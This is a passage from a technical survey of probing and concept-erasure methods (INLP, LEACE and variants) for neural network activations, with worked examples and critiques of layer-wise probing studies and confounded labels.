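where β is the point's coordinate along the main-task direction multiplied by its concept label, and is therefore positive. For small θ, the first term loses only about θ²/2, while the second gains in proportion to θ, so the score rises above 1. The other training points started above 1, and a small enough turn keeps them there. The turned classifier has the same length and a higher minimum score, so its margin is wider.

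In the earlier four-point example, let the first coordinate be the concept and the second the main task. The concept-only direction is (1, 0), and the signed points (1, 1) and (4, −1) are 1 and 4 away from its boundary. Turning the direction 10° toward the main-task axis changes these distances to 1.16 and 3.77. The margin, which is the smaller distance, keeps growing until it reaches 1.41 at the direction (1, 1).

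INLP would then delete (1, 1):

| Activation | Concept | Main task | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | + | (0, 0) |
| (4, −1) | + | − | (2.5, −2.5) |
| (−1, −1) | − | − | (0, 0) |
| (−4, 1) | − | + | (−2.5, 2.5) |

A network that reads only the second coordinate could label all four activations before the deletion, but now it cannot label the two at the origin. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network had used the concept. The concept is still readable from the other two activations. A second round of INLP would delete (1, −1) and move all four activations to the origin, which destroys both features.

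The concept and main-task labels in this table agree for two activations and disagree for two, so they are uncorrelated overall. The lemma only requires them to be related at the points nearest the boundary. Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the concept has a single coordinate, this third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient, so without it the hard-margin probe does not use the main-task features.

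The problem depends on how the researcher fits the probe. A logistic probe trained for a long time without a penalty approaches the same (1, 1) direction. But a very strong penalty keeps it at (1, 0), and deleting that direction removes the concept and leaves the main task intact. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a variant of INLP that trains each classifier on examples from only one main-task class. In the four-point example, the two activations with a positive main-task label, (1, 1) and (−4, 1), differ only in the first coordinate, so an SVM fitted to them with an offset points exactly along (1, 0).

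### Tests on classifiers that ignore the concept

Kumar and colleagues then checked whether INLP does this kind of damage in practice. They trained main-task classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers would not learn to use it. They froze each classifier and applied INLP to its activations. If INLP deleted only the concept, the classifier's accuracy would not change.

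| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Accuracy after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | whether a sentence contains a number word | sentence length | 50% |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another | negation words | about 50% |
| Twitter-PAN16 | whether a tweet mentions a user | author's gender | below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | positive or negative sentiment | author's race | below 60% |

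They varied how often the concept and main-task labels agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. The table's figures for the three real datasets apply whenever the labels were correlated. On the synthetic data, accuracy fell to 50% even when the labels were uncorrelated, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping INLP early was not a reliable remedy. In the synthetic data with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, INLP had made a classifier that originally ignored sentence length depend on it, so that changing only the length of a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

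These experiments show that a drop in accuracy after INLP does not prove that a model used the concept, but they are less clear about what causes the drop. The collapse on uncorrelated synthetic data suggests that too many rounds do harm regardless of correlation. Comparing INLP with the deletion of random directions can reveal some of this harm. However, random directions rarely line up with the main-task feature, so the comparison does not correct for cases where the probe's direction does.

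Kumar and colleagues found a related failure in adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its main task while preventing a probe from reading the concept. On MultiNLI, the classifier still depended on negation words afterwards. They recommend testing every removal method on a classifier that ignores the concept, to check that the method does not make the classifier start using it.

### Erasing a concept from class averages

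Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, avoid training a classifier altogether. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, uses only averages and covariances. For two classes, let δ again be the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance of all the activations. The method replaces x with

x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is the covariance-corrected readout Σ⁻¹δ applied to x, scaled so that its averages over the two classes differ by 1. Subtracting that multiple of δ from x makes the two classes' average activations equal. Among all linear maps with an offset that do this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

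In the four-point example, δ is (5, 0). LEACE moves (1, 1) and (−4, 1) to the same point, (−1.5, 1), and the other two activations to (1.5, −1). Each point then contains one activation from each concept class, so no readout can recover the concept. The second coordinate, which encodes the main task, does not change.

Belrose and colleagues proved that the class averages are equal if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction under any convex loss. If the averages are equal, the averaging step from Belrose's theorem about the mean difference gives every example the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, moving the predictor a small step from the best constant along their difference lowers the expected logistic loss.

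If two classes have the same average, a plane also can't separate them perfectly, because the shared average would have to be on both sides of the plane. With XOR labels on the corners of a square, for example, both classes average to the centre. LEACE makes the class averages equal on the data used to fit it, so a hard-margin SVM has no solution on that data.

This is true even for 256 activations in 4,096 dimensions, where an SVM could previously separate almost any labelling. It is also true for random labels, so it doesn't show that LEACE has removed the concept from new examples.

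LEACE also changed the result of an amnesic probing experiment. Belrose and colleagues deleted information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than guessing. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because LEACE deletes far less unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also favours replacing INLP, either with LEACE or with a method that deletes the mean-difference direction.

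Even two methods that equalise the class averages can give different estimates of how much a network uses a concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was 0.69 before erasure and stayed at that level when they erased random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates. The model depends on something that LEACE deletes, but using SAL alone would have greatly exaggerated the effect.

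### Equal averages with 90% accuracy

The guarantee covers convex losses, but accuracy is not one. Suppose activations have a single coordinate. Class A is at +1 with probability 0.9 and at −9 with probability 0.1, and class B is its mirror image, at −1 with probability 0.9 and at +9 with probability 0.1. Both averages are zero:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0

A logistic probe learns nothing from these classes because its best weight is exactly zero. At that weight, its average loss is 0.69. At a weight of 1, the loss falls to 0.31 on the 90% of examples near the boundary but rises to about 9 on the rest, for an average of 1.18. A hinge-loss probe with an L2 penalty also has a best weight of zero.

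Yet a linear classifier that predicts A when the activation is positive and B when it is negative is right 90% of the time. Minimising a convex loss does not find this classifier, because its few large errors outweigh its many correct answers. The two classes satisfy LEACE's condition but not the earlier one from Ravfogel and colleagues, who defined a concept as linearly guarded only if no linear classifier predicts it more accurately than guessing the most common label.

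### What other readouts recover after LEACE

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a concept can remain in real activations after erasure. The study applied LEACE to activations from four image networks, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. For each of 85 pairs of attributes, it treated one as the task and erased the other. The table gives the AUROC for the erased attribute, with ranges across the four networks.

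| Readout | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row follows from the guarantee, because a logistic probe fitted to those activations gives every example the same score. The second row is slightly above 0.5 because LEACE estimates the class averages from a finite sample, so the averages do not match exactly on new data. The third row shows that most of the information remained in a nonlinear form.

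The error on new data can be much larger when the sample is small. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) fitted erasers for language model activations to only 120 examples, then trained new linear probes on separate data. Its two held-out scores were 0.66 and 0.73 after LEACE deleted one direction, 0.67 and 0.75 after INLP deleted 20, and about 0.89 and about 0.93 after random deletions. LEACE and INLP both hid much, but not all, of the concept from a linear probe.

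In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE only reduced the accuracy of predicting whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English from 88.0% to 84.5%. Two methods designed to remove nonlinear information, FaRM and KRaM, reduced it to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also lowered accuracy on the main task from 75.8% to 73.9%, while LEACE barely changed it.

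The nonlinear information that remains after erasure matters for amnesic probing because a network's later layers are also nonlinear and may be able to use it. Belrose and colleagues had left open whether training could circumvent erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that it did. The experiment applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, an image network, to erase information about each picture's background while the whole network was being trained. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98 because the two classes had the same average but spread in different directions. Within two layers, linear probes could read the background again.

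If LEACE leaves a network's output unchanged, the network may have used nonlinear information about the concept that LEACE did not remove. A linear probe cannot rule this out. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) checked its erasure of syntactic information only with linear probes, but concluded that the effect of nonlinear information should be negligible. It also based this conclusion on how the models performed after it erased all the syntactic information. Their performance is better evidence than the probe results because it concerns what the models could still use, but a nonlinear probe would have tested the claim directly.

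### When the concept and the task are correlated

Unlike a hard-margin SVM, LEACE does not depend on a few points near the boundary, but a correlation across the whole dataset still affects it. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are nine times as common as the other two activations in the four-point example. The concept and main-task labels then agree 90% of the time, and the mean difference points along (1.3, 0.8), which includes some of the main-task feature.

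After LEACE, the activations lie on a line. Apart from a change of scale, their positions are those of the one-coordinate example:

| Original activation | Share of the data | Concept | Main task | Position after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45% | + | + | +1 |
| (4, −1) | 5% | + | − | −9 |
| (−1, −1) | 45% | − | − | −1 |
| (−4, 1) | 5% | − | + | +9 |

The sign of the position gives the main-task label exactly, so it also predicts the concept correctly 90% of the time. No erasure method can prevent this inference without damaging the main task. But someone who also knows the main-task label can determine the concept perfectly from the position. When that label is positive, a position of +1 means the concept is positive and +9 means it is negative.

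He and colleagues proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If the concept and task labels are correlated and the task classes still have different average representations, the concept classes cannot have the same average representation both overall and within each task class.

He and colleagues examined a practical case with 19,237 chest X-rays, using activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on such images. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appears in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. To stop LEACE from removing information about the diagnosis along with information about the tube, they also tested a variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the average activations of images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis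 class.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube given the diagnosis, logistic probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube given the diagnosis, better of two readouts | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasing the tube with LEACE made a collapsed lung much harder for a linear probe to detect, but a small neural network lost little accuracy. A researcher who measured only the linear probe's drop in accuracy, as part of an amnesic probing study, might conclude that the diagnosis depended heavily on the tube. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of that drop while hiding the tube about as well, so most of the drop came from deleting information about the diagnosis itself. In the weighted four-point example, TC-LEACE would remove the concept without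 changing the main-task coordinate.

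## Finding the layer where information appears

Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the method affected which layer seemed most important. A similar problem arises in a simpler and much more common experiment, in which researchers fit a probe at every layer, plot the probes' accuracy against depth, and conclude that the network stores or computes the information where the curve rises or peaks.

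### The first curves

Alain and Bengio drew such curves for two networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using probes that predicted the same classes from intermediate layers. One network, ResNet-50, has 16 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. A block's output consists of channels, and each channel records one kind of feature at every position in the image. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number.

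| Place in ResNet-50 | Inputs to the probe | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 | 99% |
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell at almost every block, so they concluded that linear separability increases steadily with depth. They were treating separability as a matter of degree, since a probe with a 31% error rate does not show that the classes are linearly separable. The number of inputs to the probe also grew with depth, which helps the later probes, but this cannot explain the whole trend. The error fell by 26 points between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of inputs stayed the same.

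In the other network, Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features. This favoured layers with only about 4,000 features over one with 426,320. They acknowledged that there was no simple way to make this fair, but 13 of the 17 probed layers had more than 100,000 features, so most comparisons were roughly even. The error again fell steadily with depth.

Both networks end with a linear classifier for these classes, so training had to make the classes linearly readable by the last layer. Other labels need not follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model, for speaker identity. Average accuracy across speakers was 70.4% at layer 3, 45.7% at layer 6 and 94.5% at layer 12.

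Researchers soon used layer curves to say where a network does particular jobs. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) concluded that BERT carries out the traditional steps of language analysis, from identifying parts of speech to working out which words refer to the same thing, in the expected order and in identifiable regions. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) argued in response that information is spread over more layers than the peak of a curve suggests.

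### Why a later layer cannot hold more information

Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such a computation cannot add information about a label. If T is the label, X the input, and H₅ and H₆ all the activations at layers 5 and 6, then

I(T; X) ≥ I(T; H₅) ≥ I(T; H₆)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

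Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised an objection to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its activations. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The same argument applies at every layer, so a curve of mutual information with the label against depth would be flat.

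Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers that read text from left to right. If the weights start random and are trained with ordinary gradient descent, two different prompts have different last-token activations with probability one. The researchers found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six language models, and they used an algorithm to recover exact prompts from the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

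The speaker curve illustrates the objection. Layer 12 of wav2vec2 receives the sound only through the layers below it, so the activations at layer 6, taken together, must contain at least as much information about the speaker as layer 12 does. The drop to 45.7% therefore shows that the speaker became harder to read from individual activations, not that the layer had lost the information.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also concluded that a perfect probe's score would depend only on how well sentences determine the label, so it would measure a property of language rather than of the network.

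An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In Basque, their best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when given BERT's activations, but only 0.29 bits when given fastText vectors. A perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT, because BERT's activation also determines which word it belongs to, and therefore its fastText vector. The information was evidently present in BERT's activations but hard to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make some information easier to extract, and called for a rigorous definition of ease.

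Alain and Bengio also recognized that information can be present in a form that is hard to use. A photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code contains as much information as the picture, but a person would see the danger in time only from the picture.

The inequality applies to the activations of all tokens together, but a single token's activation can gain information because attention copies it from other tokens. Before the first layer, the full stop that ends "The city of Oslo is in Venezuela" has the same activation as the full stop in any other statement of that length, so no readout could use it to tell true from false. In later layers, it can contain information about the whole statement. A rising curve at one token may therefore reflect information copied from another token that held it in an earlier layer.

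### Information that a given readout can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition that makes a rising curve meaningful. They first fix a family V of allowed readouts, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about the label Y is the lowest average loss that any readout f in the family can reach from the activation X:

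H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f(Y | X)

The usable information is the improvement over the best readout in the family that ignores the activation:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader who cannot break the code can use that information only after decryption.

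For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their XOR. The next layer keeps both coordinates and adds their product as a third. For linear probes, the first layer has 0 bits of usable information about the label and the second has 1 bit, because the third coordinate gives the label directly. For readouts that can also multiply two coordinates, both layers have 1 bit. A researcher using linear probes would conclude that the label appears at the second layer, while one using the larger family would find it already at the first, so a claim about where information appears is incomplete unless it names the family of readouts.

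The result depends on the evaluation metric as well as the probe family. In the earlier one-coordinate example, where the two classes have equal averages, there is no usable information for a logistic probe, yet the AUROC is 0.81. He et al. make the more general point that a linear score can be informative under AUROC even when the class averages are equal.

### One set of labels with two meanings

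Choosing a family of readouts does not settle what the labels stand for. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning differently. They gave the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B 750 problems, 250 from each of three benchmarks:

- LogiQA 2.0, for deduction, in which the conclusion must follow from given rules;
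- ARC-Challenge, for induction, in which one generalises from observed patterns;
- αNLI, for abduction, in which one picks the best explanation of two observations.

They fitted a logistic probe to the last token of the prompt at every layer and tested it with five-fold cross-validation over the problems. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose to 100% at layer 32. A permutation test with 5,000 label shuffles gave p < 0.0002. Measures of the clusters' shape and overlap also indicated three distinct groups.

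Every deductive problem came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. These benchmarks differ in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI offers two answers where the others offer four. A probe could therefore score 100% by distinguishing the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the model works out the kind of reasoning by layer 32.

All the prompts end with the same words, so before the first layer the last token's activation is the same for every problem, and any readout is at chance. The number of answer options is obvious from the rest of the prompt, and the curve's early rise must partly reflect attention bringing such information to the last token. A probe that averaged the activations of all the tokens would probably identify the benchmark much earlier.

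Sahoo and colleagues ran several controls of varying strength. A probe that predicted the benchmark also reached 100%, but this was inevitable because the benchmark labels are the original labels under other names. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, which is puzzling because it could have scored 66.7% by identifying every αNLI problem and assigning the rest to one benchmark. Accuracy remained nearly perfect when they used only the four-option problems, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation.

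For their main control, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to subtract from the activations whatever could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format. The result does not support so strong a conclusion. Subtracting the effect of the benchmark makes the three groups' average activations almost equal, and the theorem in *LEACE* shows that when the averages are equal, no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction. The benchmark labels are identical to the reasoning labels, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length.

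They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description was the expected one 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They take this as evidence of a largely uniform strategy. But with several hundred problems, the difference is about five standard errors, so the written reasoning probably did vary somewhat with the benchmark.

Finally, they added the difference between two group averages to the activations on at most 15 problems that the model had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions apparently did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The test showed no special effect of the direction, but with so few problems it could easily have missed one.

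Together, the results show that this experiment cannot distinguish kinds of reasoning from benchmarks, but the model may still represent the kinds of reasoning.

### Why a stricter classifier would not have helped

A hard-margin SVM trained on the same activations and labels would have found the same planes whether the researcher called a class "deductive" or "LogiQA". Fitting the planes would have been easy, since each training set had 600 points in 5,120 dimensions. A wide margin would have shown that the groups differ a great deal, as one would expect of three benchmarks on different subjects.

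The permutation test checks whether the labels are related to the activations at all. They were related through the benchmark, so the test correctly gave a tiny p-value. The control tasks described earlier also use random labels, and could not have separated the two explanations either.

Better data can separate a label from a variable that varies with it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. It used a 2×2 dataset and rewritten prompts to weaken the correlation between test settings and the usual benchmark format. The probes largely tracked format, and failed when a prompt's format changed. This is stronger evidence of a format effect than a result obtained by subtracting a variable identical to the label.

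An easier check is to predict the labels from the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this for several published studies with classifiers given only short runs of characters or words. Published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education or social status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but the text classifiers reached 92–98%. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes had a much larger advantage over text classifiers. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons labelled only 49% of the Spanish-word statements correctly, compared with up to 97% for their probes. On the three reasoning benchmarks, a text classifier would probably have been nearly perfect, which would have exposed the problem before anyone fitted a probe.

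### How the readout can move the peak

Even with sound labels, the layer where information seems to appear depends on how the probe is compared with a baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect for parts of speech in ELMo. The usual comparison subtracts the score of a probe on context-free word vectors from the score of a probe on a layer. By this measure, ELMo's first layer gained 0.20 bits of usable information and its second 0.16. Hewitt and colleagues instead gave both probes the word vector, so a layer had to supply only what the word vector lacked. The gains became 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, the usual comparison showed part-of-speech information fading in later layers, but the new one showed that the part not available from the word vector remained readable much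 deeper.

A fixed L2 penalty may also tilt the curve, because it has less effect on longer activations, and activations usually get longer with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that activation length often grows by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains part of this growth. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a length of about √L, so a new layer must produce a larger output to change the sum much.

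The earlier two-dimensional example of true and false statements shows how large the effect could be. With ample data and λ = 0.01, a logistic probe is over 99.9% accurate. If the activations are a tenth as long but otherwise identical, its accuracy falls to about 87%. At a hundredth of the length it is 84%, no better than the mean-difference readout. Three layers with these activation lengths, increasing with depth but otherwise identical, would produce a rising accuracy curve. Standardising the activations at each layer would make the curve flat.

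Researchers have measured the growth in activation length, and *RAPTOR* measured how tuning the penalty affects accuracy averaged over layers. It is an inference that these two effects together move the peak in a real experiment. Sahoo and colleagues used the same penalty strength at every layer, so if they did not rescale the activations, these effects may partly explain the slow rise in their curve.

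Accuracy also has a ceiling, and Polo and colleagues' maps of capacity by layer and token still showed changes when accuracy was close to it. Usable information has the same limit, since the loss of an unpenalised linear probe can approach zero on any separable classes. Near the ceiling, a single problem could also decide whether layer 32 or a neighbour has the highest accuracy, because one error in 750 problems gives a score of 99.9%.

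Choosing the best layer by its score on the test data inflates that score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at each of 40 layers, and the researcher tests it on 100 examples. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 89% on average, and which layer came out best would be pure chance. Real layers make similar errors, so the effect is smaller. Sahoo and colleagues chose layer 32 by the same cross-validated accuracy that they report. Choosing among 41 candidates cannot raise a score from 33% to 100%, so the separation they found is not in doubt, though layer 32 may not be the best layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a safer procedure, choosing the best of 80 layers on one dataset and then testing the chosen probes on others.

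### Predicting activations from features

All these curves show how well a readout can predict a label from a layer, but not how much of the layer's activity the label accounts for. Shen and colleagues measured the latter by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe uses ridge regression to predict an activation from a list of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sound, the grammar and the word. They score it by the share of variance it fails to explain:

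unexplained variance = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares)

They then remove one group of features, refit the probe, and record how much the unexplained variance rises. The increase measures what that group contributes beyond the others, and it puts different features on a common scale. Accuracies for different features are not directly comparable, because identifying one of about 250 speakers is a different task from identifying a speech sound.

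In the basic wav2vec2 model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with up to 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with up to 70.3%, but removing speech sounds from the encoding probe reduced its performance more than removing the speaker did. The contrast was sharper in the top layers of a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds there well above chance, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance, while removing the speaker left nearly all of it unexplained.

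The method also helps separate correlated features, such as a word's identity and its grammatical role. In both BERT and the speech models, removing the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even when the word features remained. So the activations contain some grammatical information that the word features do not supply.

A network may still use a feature whose measured contribution is small. In the two-dimensional truth example, suppose the unrelated feature has a variance of 100 instead of 1. Truth then explains only 0.5% of the total variance, but a linear readout that cancels the unrelated feature is still almost perfect, and a later layer could do the same. The size of a contribution also depends on how the researcher describes the feature. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word features from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution fell to about 57% of its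 original size. It is therefore safer to compare one feature across layers or models than to rank different features.

An encoding probe would have shown that the benchmark and the kind of reasoning were confounded in the reasoning experiment, though it could not have separated their effects. With both among its features, removing either one would have left the probe's predictions unchanged. Each would therefore have appeared to contribute almost nothing, although removing both would have raised the unexplained variance.
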